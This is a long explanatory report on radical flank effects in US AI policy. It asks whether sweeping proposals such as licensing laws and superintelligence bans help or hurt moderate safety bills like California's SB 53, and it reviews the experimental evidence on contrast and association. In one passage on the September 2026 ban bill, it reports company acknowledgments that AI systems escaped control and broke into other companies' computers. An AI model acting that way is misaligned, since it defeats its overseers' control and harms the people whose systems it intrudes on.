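# Radical flank effects in AI legislation: whether sweeping proposals help or hurt moderate safety bills

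## What a radical flank effect is and which AI bills it concerns

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same cause. The extreme groups, whose demands or methods are visibly further from the mainstream, form the radical flank. The effect is positive when the flank raises support for the moderates and negative when it lowers it. The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, in *The Politics of Women's Liberation*, for revolutionary women's groups beside which other feminists "could appear respectable". The sociologist Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" and found, in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, that moderate Black organizations took in more money as radical ones emerged.

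The same question applies to American legislation on artificial intelligence. Since 2024, legislators and advocacy groups have written AI bills that vary widely in scope. A maximalist draft would license, pause, ban or shut down advanced AI development, often with criminal penalties. A moderate bill would allow development to continue but require disclosure, incident reports, testing or similar safeguards. Both kinds mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

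People who want AI safety laws disagree about whether the most far-reaching drafts help. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, released a sweeping model law that had no sponsor in Congress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through it section by section in *RTFB* and quoted a reader, Jules Robins, who hoped it would at least move the "Overton window", the range of policies people treat as open to serious discussion. Other sympathizers feared that promoting a bill with no backers would narrow that range.

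### The effect as a difference

Robins and the pessimists were making opposite guesses about one quantity. Let S stand for support for a moderate bill, whether in votes, in a poll or in a governor's willingness to sign. The radical flank effect of a maximalist draft is then

Effect = S(with the draft) − S(without the draft)

Suppose 52 percent of a legislature votes for a transparency bill while a proposed ban is also in the news. With that same vote, the radical flank effect is plus four points if 48 percent would have voted for the bill without the proposed ban, and minus four points if 56 percent would have.

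Nobody ever observes the second term, the counterfactual, because each legislature votes only once, either with the draft or without it. Comparing support for the two proposals does not measure the effect either, because a transparency bill can outpoll a ban by thirty points whether the ban helped or hurt it.

Comparing support before and after a draft appears is the obvious substitute, but it can mislead, as events in September 2026 show. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Later that month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. A positive radical flank effect would look much like this. But the Associated Press report that ran as Fortune's *‘It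 doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) attributed the governors' moves to the 2028 presidential race, in which likely candidates wanted to show that they took AI seriously. Alarming news may also have played a part. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their systems escaped control and broke into other companies' computers. Those incidents could have prompted both the governors and the sponsors to act, without either group influencing the other.

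Comparing places has a similar weakness. Newspapers in every state cover a federal ban proposal at once, so there is no unexposed state to compare against. Survey researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which respondents read about a radical proposal. This lets them estimate both terms, but only for people reading a short text, not for a committee chair who must consider donors, colleagues and an election.

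Removing one bill leaves the rest of the radical flank in place. If Sanders and Casar had never written their draft, legislators would still have known of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and of the later statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in favor of prohibiting superintelligence. The effect of one draft may therefore be small even where the flank as a whole matters a good deal. The effect also depends on the audience. A draft that hardly anyone has heard of can have almost no effect on public opinion, though it may still affect the staff and lobbyists who read it. A ban proposal might make a disclosure law look moderate to an AI company but make the whole subject look fringe to a swing-district legislator.

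### Radical demands made by ordinary means

"Radical" can describe a group's agenda (what it demands) or its tactics (how it pursues those demands). A group can easily be radical in one but not the other. Protesters may block a road to win a minor change in a planning rule, and a lobbyist may use an ordinary meeting to ask for a worldwide shutdown of AI research.

Proposing a law is a conventional political tactic, like lobbying, even when the law's contents are drastic. The Center for AI Policy registered to lobby, held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, briefed congressional staff four times and put out a press release. Sanders filed his bills in the Senate in the usual way.

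This limits how much of the older research applies to AI bills. Much of it concerns groups that were radical in their methods, up to and including armed struggle. Scholars of civil resistance have typically found that violence by one part of a movement makes state repression of the whole movement look legitimate, which is a negative radical flank effect. That mechanism doesn't apply to filing a bill, which gives a government nothing to repress. An experiment in which participants read about vandalism or blockades also tests tactics, so its result may not hold for a proposal that shocks people only by what it would do. This difference can help the maximalist drafts, since they don't embarrass moderates by breaking the law. It may also weaken them, because a bill without a sponsor causes no disruption that anyone needs to resolve.

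Opponents sometimes ignore the distinction. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson attacked the 2024 model law and noted that other causes have extremists too, citing the climate protesters of Just Stop Oil and the Unabomber. The comparison associated the text of a statute with sabotage and murder.

The theory also assumes that the audience sees radicals and moderates as parts of one cause. This fairly clearly holds for the Center for AI Policy and the groups behind California's safety bills, which Chilson described as closely tied to the same donors. It is less clear for the Sanders bills, which come from the progressive wing of Congress and, in one case, address electricity prices and union jobs as well as catastrophic risk. A voter may see that bill as part of a fight with big technology companies and not connect it with a rule about incident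 reports.

### What the bills would do

The table lists the three maximalist drafts, the two state laws used here as the moderate cases, and California's SB 1047, which falls between them.

| Proposal | Date and sponsor | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximalist** | | | |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (model law) | April 2024; Center for AI Policy, no sponsor in Congress | Federal permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment; emergency powers to halt AI work | 10 to 25 years in prison for the gravest violations; civil liability |
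| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | March 2026; Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | No building or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes further laws | No fines or prison terms |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | September 2026; Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
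| **Between** | | | |
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024; Wiener; vetoed | Safety precautions before release of the largest models | Civil penalties |
| **Moderate** | | | |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents | Civil penalties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Largely the same as SB 53 | Civil penalties |

The 2024 model law is the most elaborate of the six. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists its main parts as a new federal agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection, and emergency powers. According to Mowshowitz, the agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. The lowest tier, for systems that used fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations in their final training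 run, would carry no restrictions. Developers in the next tier would register their training plans in advance and test every month. If a system scored 80 percent on any one of a set of capability tests, they would have to stop training and report it.

From the third tier up, a developer would need separate permits for the hardware, for the training run, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deploying the model to users. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days. The agency would define the fourth tier within a year of passage, and Mowshowitz read the criteria as effectively a ban, since no existing technique could satisfy them. Companies would be legally liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit, lied on an application or defied an emergency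 order would face 10 to 25 years in prison.

The emergency powers drew the most criticism. A president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. Chilson wrote that the agency's head could also shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the group's director, Green-Lowe, replied that such orders would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Chilson also described an agency governing everything from weather forecasting to weapons, but the draft provided a form of under two pages for weather forecasting, self-driving cars and other specialized uses. Green-Lowe was more accurate on the details, though even on his reading one appointed official could have stopped the industry for two months.

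A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) proposed a narrower version. It exempted developers that spent under $1 billion on training, and it relied on independent auditors to certify a model before the government issued a deployment permit. It still counts as maximalist because it was a licensing law. The group has since wound down most of its work and is looking for money to revive it.

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The Senate text would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. It defines these as any site used for AI "at scale" and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The bill would not restrict models themselves, so companies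 could keep training them in the data centers they already had.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium go much further than the moratorium itself. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains from AI, and new data centers neither raise household electricity bills nor harm the climate. Local communities would get a veto over construction. The bill would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which currently means nearly all of them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, called this "a reasonable pause". Because product approval is a condition for ending the pause, the bill also amounts to a demand for licensing.

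Of the three bills, only the superintelligence bill would permanently ban a kind of AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place. The department would then supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

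The summary leaves out a clause that broadens the ban. Del Schlangen, a critic who read the full text for Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), found that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors had said that current models can automate research. Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already run, and noted that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If his reading is right, the bill would ban part of the present industry as well as a future technology, which goes far beyond anything moderate groups have sought.

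### Why "moderate" is a relative term

The two state laws are modest by comparison. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, describes their requirements as largely similar. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and they face civil penalties if they don't. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires a company to get a government permit before it trains or releases a model.

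Some critics still find these bills excessive. *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary published on the libertarian Reason Foundation's site, treated the bill as a transfer of power from the legislature to the executive. But a commentator at LawAI judged both RAISE and SB 1047 far better than the average AI bill.

The disagreement is widest over SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. According to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation*, it would have required the makers of the most advanced models to take steps to guarantee their safety before release. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, a hundred times the model law's threshold for registration and monthly testing. Scott Alexander, in the blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, called it "a pretty good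 bill" after hearing people on Twitter say that it would ban open-source AI, or all AI. Chilson granted that its language was milder than the model law's but expected a "similarly authoritarian" effect, because developers would have to prove in advance that their models could not cause critical damage. The bill's text set a safety duty without a general permit system, but its critics thought the duty would work like a permit. It belongs in the middle because of this disagreement over its likely effects.

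Reactions like these are a poor basis for sorting the bills. If "moderate" meant "acceptable to most legislators", a maximalist draft that made another bill acceptable would also change that bill's category, so the definition would include the effect being studied. Sorting bills by content avoids this circularity. A bill is moderate if a developer may proceed while meeting its duties, and maximalist if the developer must stop or wait for permission.

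An AI proposal's distance from the mainstream can change even when its content does not, and it has changed a good deal since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that, as Reason (2025) described it, would have required developers of advanced AI to submit their models' details to the Energy Department for testing and approval. This was a form of licensing, this time with sponsors from both parties. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate from that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had until then dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks. In June the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off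 the market, and analysts at the Center for American Progress called the outcome an emerging system of "de facto licensing".

Companies and mainstream advocates moved as well. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, includes evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, according to Khan's (2026) close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Independent audits had been the core of the Center for AI Policy's draft fourteen months earlier, though as a condition for a permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment in the most serious cases. A power to pause deployment helped make the model law look extreme in 2024, but the newer proposal would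 apply it to one developer or system at a time, after a violation or a finding of substantial risk.

In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) summarized a bipartisan draft that relied on voluntary standards and would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, a step known as preemption. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but, because of the preemption, still worse than nothing as written. A single scale from moderate to radical doesn't capture how a bill can be lenient toward companies while drastically limiting the states.

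The timing gives little support for crediting the model law with the shift since 2024, although many of its ideas have since become respectable. Its drafters had been making their case for two years before the debate changed, and by Bullock's dating, it changed when news came out about what one company's model could do.

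## How an extreme proposal can make a moderate bill look reasonable

A sweeping bill might help a moderate one through contrast, because people tend to judge a proposal as less extreme when they see it beside a more extreme one. Someone who has just read about a bill with 20-year prison terms for building superintelligence may find a requirement to publish a safety framework mild by comparison.

Contrast produces a positive radical flank effect only if several steps happen in order. People first encounter the extreme option, then see the moderate one as less radical than they otherwise would. Because most people think of themselves as reasonable, they feel closer to the moderate group, which now looks reasonable. Psychologists call this feeling identification, and it leads people to support the group more.

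This process can fail at any step. A legislator who never hears of the extreme draft can't compare the moderate bill with it. Another may agree that a disclosure law is milder than a ban but not identify with the law's supporters. A third may like those supporters but vote no because of a large employer in the district.

### The experiments on radical agendas and radical tactics

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the whole chain in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. They varied the flank's agenda and tactics separately, which earlier researchers had not tried. Their design is therefore relevant to a flank that makes drastic demands by ordinary means, as the sponsors of the sweeping AI bills do.

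The larger experiment, with 1,656 people, concerned the climate movement. Participants first read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of a group called Climate Action Today. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It pursued that goal either with peaceful marches and teach-ins or by damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

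Everyone then read the same description of another group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, circulated petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. Any difference in its average ratings beyond chance therefore had to come from what people had read about Climate Action Today.

The other experiment, with 1,116 people, had the same design but was about animal rights. Depending on the version, one group wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat eating or a complete end to the use of animals for food. In the versions with radical tactics, its activists blocked traffic, doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, was the same in every version and held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

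The table gives average support for the unchanging moderate group in each condition.

| What participants read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

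Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates in both experiments. Across the two agendas, they raised support for Global Warming Warning from 69.31 to 73.15. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average). If one person were drawn at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the tactics had no effect.

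The intermediate measures changed as a contrast effect would predict. In the climate experiment, when the other group used radical tactics, participants saw Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical (ratings fell from 19.14 to 14.94) and identified with the group more (from 53.78 to 59.02). Their willingness to attend one of its events or sign its petition rose from 48.88 to 53.13. The effect was similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, although Republicans liked the moderate groups less to begin with.

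The evidence that these steps occur is stronger than the evidence for their order. Simpson and colleagues randomly assigned the descriptions but only measured perceived radicalness and identification, so some participants may have come to identify with the moderates because they supported them, rather than the other way around. The researchers also found a possible second route, in which people support the moderate group because they assume others approve of it. When they controlled for this route in the climate experiment, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support was negative. They took this as a sign that radical tactics also hurt the moderates by association, but that the positive influences, including contrast, outweighed this harm.

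Both experiments compared a moderate group paired with a radical group to a moderate group paired with another moderate group. No participant read about the moderate group alone. The closest legislative equivalent would be to compare support for a transparency bill in a year with a ban proposal to support for the same bill in a year with a second transparency bill. That is narrower than comparing a year with a ban proposal to one without it.

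### What a radical agenda did on its own

A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues concluded that tactics are what matter. They suggested that people see actions as better evidence than statements of purpose, which groups can craft to look good.

If that conclusion holds for legislation, there is less reason to expect a sweeping draft to help, because filing a bill is a moderate tactic and only the draft's agenda is radical. But a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect, and the published averages allow a more precise answer.

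The condition most like a draft law combined a radical agenda with moderate tactics. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates was 70.19 in that condition and 68.44 when both agenda and tactics were moderate, a gain of 1.75 points. In the animal rights experiment, the corresponding figures were 5.12 and 4.90, a gain of 0.22 points.

The following confidence intervals are a calculation made here and do not appear in the paper. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit reasonably well with the data. For a difference between two averages it is approximately

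Difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. The paper gives the standard deviations but not the size of each condition, so the calculation assumes that the four were equal, with 414 people each in the climate experiment and 279 in the animal rights experiment.

| Effect of a radical agenda with moderate tactics | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | In standard deviations |
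|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (100-point scale) | +1.75 | −2.04 to +5.54 | +0.06 |
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | +0.22 | −0.06 to +0.50 | +0.13 |
| Both, weighted by precision | | −0.02 to +0.19 standard deviations | +0.09 |

All three intervals include zero, so the data do not show that a radical agenda helps, though they don't rule out a small benefit. The combined estimate is nearly two-thirds the size of the effect the researchers found for tactics, and most of its interval lies above zero. A substantial harm fits the data poorly. To reliably detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each condition, roughly five times as many as the climate experiment had.

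The evidence that tactics matter more than agenda is also weaker than it first appears. The same kind of calculation, applied to the group that was radical only in its tactics and the group that was radical only in its agenda, gives a difference of 3.33 points in the climate experiment (interval −0.37 to 7.03) and 0.20 points in the animal rights experiment (interval −0.08 to 0.48). Both intervals include zero, so neither experiment alone shows a clear difference between the two groups. Combining the experiments gives a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.23, which only just excludes zero.

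Part of that difference may come from participants seeing a bigger gap between the moderate and radical tactics than between the moderate and radical agendas. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics raised the perceived radicalness of Climate Action Today's tactics by 46 points, while the radical agenda raised that of its agenda by only 26. Many participants apparently thought that phasing out fossil fuels over 15 years was already fairly radical, so the one-year deadline stood out less. A more extreme demand might have had a larger effect on how people saw the moderates.

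But dislike of the radicals can't be the whole explanation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda, which demanded that people stop using animals for food, cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics involving blood and entrails cut support for the group that used them about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99, yet only the tactics clearly helped the moderates. A ban on advanced AI could likewise be very unpopular without making a disclosure law any more popular.

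The radical agenda did have one measurable benefit in that experiment. It increased identification with the moderate group, which rose from 3.89 to 4.28 when tactics were moderate. The climate experiment, which had a larger sample and better measures, did not clearly reproduce the effect.

Bills also differ from the agendas in these experiments in ways that could shift the result in either direction. Participants read a sentence or two about what a group wanted. A draft law sets out permits, prison terms and emergency powers in detail and requires effort to write, so readers may take it more seriously than a mission statement. But most people will hear about a bill only through a headline, if at all.

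### How well the result has held up

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments, run before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. In one condition both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in a third a peaceful main group had a smaller, violent flank. Only the groups' methods varied, not their demands.

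Their British experiment, with 485 participants, concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. The violent flank harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group was violent. This effect, 0.50 standard deviations, is more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

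The result supports the claim that moderates can gain, but not that they gain by looking less extreme. Participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside the violent one (2.32 versus 2.08), yet they supported it more and identified with it more. They may have sided with the peaceful activists as the better of the two groups, without seeing their methods as any milder. The slight rise in perceived extremity is what we would expect from association, so the two processes may have been operating at once.

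The American experiment, with 455 participants, was about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. The violent flank vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant, and its perceived extremity hardly changed. The comparison hurt the violent group more than it helped the peaceful one, as support for the violent group was 1.91 beside a peaceful group and 2.70 beside another violent one.

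Dasch and colleagues suspected that the American experiment was too small to detect the moderates' gain. They also noted that its article, unlike the British one, described the two groups as having split from a single organization. People who already sympathized with environmental causes did support the peaceful group significantly more when the other group was violent. People who did not sympathize showed no such difference, but the test of whether the two reactions differed was inconclusive.

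If the benefit comes mainly from sympathizers, it would do little for a bill that needs the votes of skeptics, such as a committee chair who thinks any regulation will send AI companies abroad. More enthusiasm among people who already want AI safety laws could still bring in money, which is the kind of gain Haines found for moderate civil rights groups.

The largest of these experiments found no benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, almost five times as many people as in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment. Participants either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions did not raise support for a more moderate climate group.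 They lowered support for the activists who carried them out, for joining the movement and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops.

Differences in country, context and the moderates' behavior may explain some of this disagreement. In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments did neither, but the researchers expected that open disavowal would strengthen the contrast. They also expected that opponents could weaken or even reverse it by persuading the public that the two wings were one group.

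### A survey around a real campaign

People in these experiments answered questions immediately after reading a short text. Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies protest movements, instead surveyed the British public before and after a real campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of the same people afterward.

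The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organization. The share of respondents who supported it rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and could have caused that rise, so Social Change Lab instead compared changes in each respondent's opinions with changes in their awareness of Just Stop Oil. Respondents whose awareness grew more between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 scale points for each additional point of awareness, and to identify with it more, by 0.14 points.

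This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after count, but the researchers could not assign awareness at random. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit. Social Change Lab replied that general interest in the climate should also have increased support for climate policies, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to such an increase. This makes the summit a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since news coverage could improve a familiar charity's image without changing opinions on policy.

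Even taken at face value, the effect was tiny. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92, partly because most people had already heard of the group. Multiplying that rise by 0.09 gives an increase of about 0.02 points in support for Friends of the Earth, which would be about a third of the total increase of 0.06 points between the surveys. A campaign that started out little known might have had more effect, because more people would have been hearing of it for the first time.

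For AI bills, the lack of a clear effect on policy views matters more than the size of the effect on support for Friends of the Earth, because a moderate bill needs support for a policy rather than an organization. Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was slightly negatively associated with support for climate policies, but the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Simpson and colleagues also found that radical tactics made no difference to participants' views on climate policy in general, even though support for the moderate group increased. Joly, a researcher in Berlin, reports a survey experiment in which people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

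### Contrast between policies

Other experiments have varied policy proposals rather than protest groups, which makes them more directly relevant to bills. They draw on spatial models of politics, in which voters and policies are points on a line and each voter prefers the nearest policy.

Suppose AI policies lie on a line from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete ban). A voter whose own position is 5 places present law at 2 and a transparency bill at 8.5. The voter opposes the bill because it is 3.5 units away, while present law is only 3. Then someone proposes a complete ban, and the voter, seeing how much further a law could go, moves their estimate of the transparency bill's position to 7.5. The bill is now 2.5 units away, closer than present law, so the voter supports it even though their own position is still 5.

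Researchers tested this reasoning in six survey experiments on American policy issues. All respondents saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme policy from one side. The extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for that policy relative to its moderate rival. It did not noticeably change respondents' own positions on the issue.

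These results are the best experimental support for the idea that a radical agenda can help without radical tactics, because the extreme options were only written positions. They are consistent with the small positive estimates in the table above, and they suggest that the agenda may matter more when people compare two policies than when they compare two groups.

Voters seem to judge politicians in a similar way. *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (2017) describes three survey experiments in Israel in which people consistently saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared next to it. However, a voter can see a candidate as centrist and still vote for someone else.

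The experiments only partly support the hope that an extreme draft will move the Overton window. Advocates who use that phrase usually expect people to become more open to regulation, but respondents' own preferences did not change. Respondents instead saw the moderate policy as closer to those preferences. This change in perception may not last once the extreme proposal drops out of the news, or once an opponent explains in detail what the moderate bill would require.

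The contrast effect also depends on how easily people can misjudge how extreme a bill is. A survey respondent who has never heard of safety frameworks can compare the bill with the other options in the survey but has little other basis for judging it. A lobbyist for an AI company has read the bill and estimated the cost of complying with it, and a proposed ban does not lower that estimate. Contrast should therefore affect public opinion more than the professionals who negotiate the text, although no experiment described here included such professionals.

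The spatial model also assumes that the proposals lie on one line. That is reasonably accurate for a transparency law and a licensing law, since both restrict AI developers, one more tightly than the other, but it fits the House draft of June 2026 badly because the draft also preempts state laws. A proposed ban on superintelligence might make the draft's voluntary standards look modest to a member of Congress, but it would have no obvious effect on how a governor saw the preemption.

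### Why a flank is not a bargaining trick

People who favor extreme proposals sometimes compare them with the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues named the technique in 1975. They asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and all of them refused. When they then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders on one trip to the zoo, about half agreed, compared with about one in six of the students who heard only the smaller request.

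Contrast could explain part of this, because a trip to the zoo looks easy beside two years of counseling. Cialdini and colleagues thought reciprocity was the main reason. Someone who withdraws a large request and makes a smaller one appears to have given something up, and the other person feels some obligation to do the same. To test this, they had one person make the large request and a different person make the smaller one, and the advantage disappeared. The second person had made no concession, so the students had no obligation to reciprocate.

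A radical flank resembles the version of the experiment that failed. If Sanders proposes a ban and a different senator proposes incident reports, the second senator hasn't retreated from anything. A colleague who rejects the ban has no reason to feel the obligation to the second senator that makes the technique work, so any benefit has to come from contrast alone or from some other mechanism.

The Center for AI Policy came closer to the real technique because it made both requests, the large one in its 2024 model law and the smaller one a year later. But Congress had never taken up the model law, so no legislator had refused it and then had to face the people they had turned down. A year is also a long time for a feeling of obligation to last.

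### The effect of time

Simpson and colleagues warned that their method favored contrast because participants read about the second group while the first was still fresh in their minds. With more time in between, they wrote, people might instead carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates, an association effect that would reduce support. They did not vary the interval, so their experiments cannot show how long it would have to be before the effect faded or turned negative.

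Social Change Lab raised a similar concern about its survey. Respondents answered questions about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth back to back, which may have made the groups seem more different than they would in ordinary life.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* compares how German news articles and readers' comments treated the disruptive group Last Generation and the more moderate Fridays for Future. Recent coverage of Last Generation was associated with more favorable treatment of Fridays for Future in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Treatment was also more favorable in comments on left-leaning outlets, but less favorable in comments on right-leaning ones. Neither Last Generation's emergence nor the accumulation of coverage over longer periods produced a robust lasting gain for the moderates.

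Survey respondents can read an extreme proposal and a moderate one in consecutive paragraphs, but American AI bills have usually come much further apart. Newsom signed SB 53 seventeen months after the Center for AI Policy released its model law, and New York's RAISE Act became law three months after that. Both Sanders bills came in 2026, too late to make either state law look moderate while legislators were voting on it.

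## How an extreme proposal can discredit a moderate bill by association

An extreme draft can also hurt a moderate bill if people see the two as parts of one project. They may then judge the moderate bill as more extreme because they link it to the extreme one, an effect psychologists call assimilation. A senator who has heard about 20-year prison terms for building superintelligence might see a disclosure bill as the first step toward such penalties.

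An extreme proposal can discredit a moderate bill only if an opponent or reporter links the two, and the audience accepts the link and judges the moderate bill by what the extreme one would do. People must see the bills as separate for the moderate one to benefit from contrast. The extreme proposal can therefore help or hurt the moderate bill, depending largely on whether people believe the link.

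People who dislike the activists who want to ban AI may distrust anything those activists support, including a moderate bill. Others reason that a group's most ambitious draft shows what it really wants, and that passing a reporting rule now would make a permit rule easier to pass later. That inference can be sound, particularly when the same group wrote both the ambitious draft and the moderate bill.

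### What ties two proposals together

Critics of AI safety bills mention money more than any other link. The lobbying arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. Friedman pointed out in *California's Controversial AI Bill* that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them fear that AI could cause human extinction.

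Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, used such ties to describe a single coalition, whose members range from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for federal rules, to Pause AI, a protest group that wants development to stop. He wrote that most of the coalition would like a pause but considers it impractical. If he is right, the radicals ask for moderate bills because they don't expect to win a pause.

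Shared vocabulary also makes it easier for opponents to link a moderate bill to an extreme one. Legislators in at least 12 states have introduced moratoriums on data centers, but according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Sanders is one of the few sponsors to justify one in terms of AI safety. A county's objections to noise and water use give opponents little to cite against an incident-reporting bill. But Sanders talks about losing control of AI, as many supporters of the moderate bills do.

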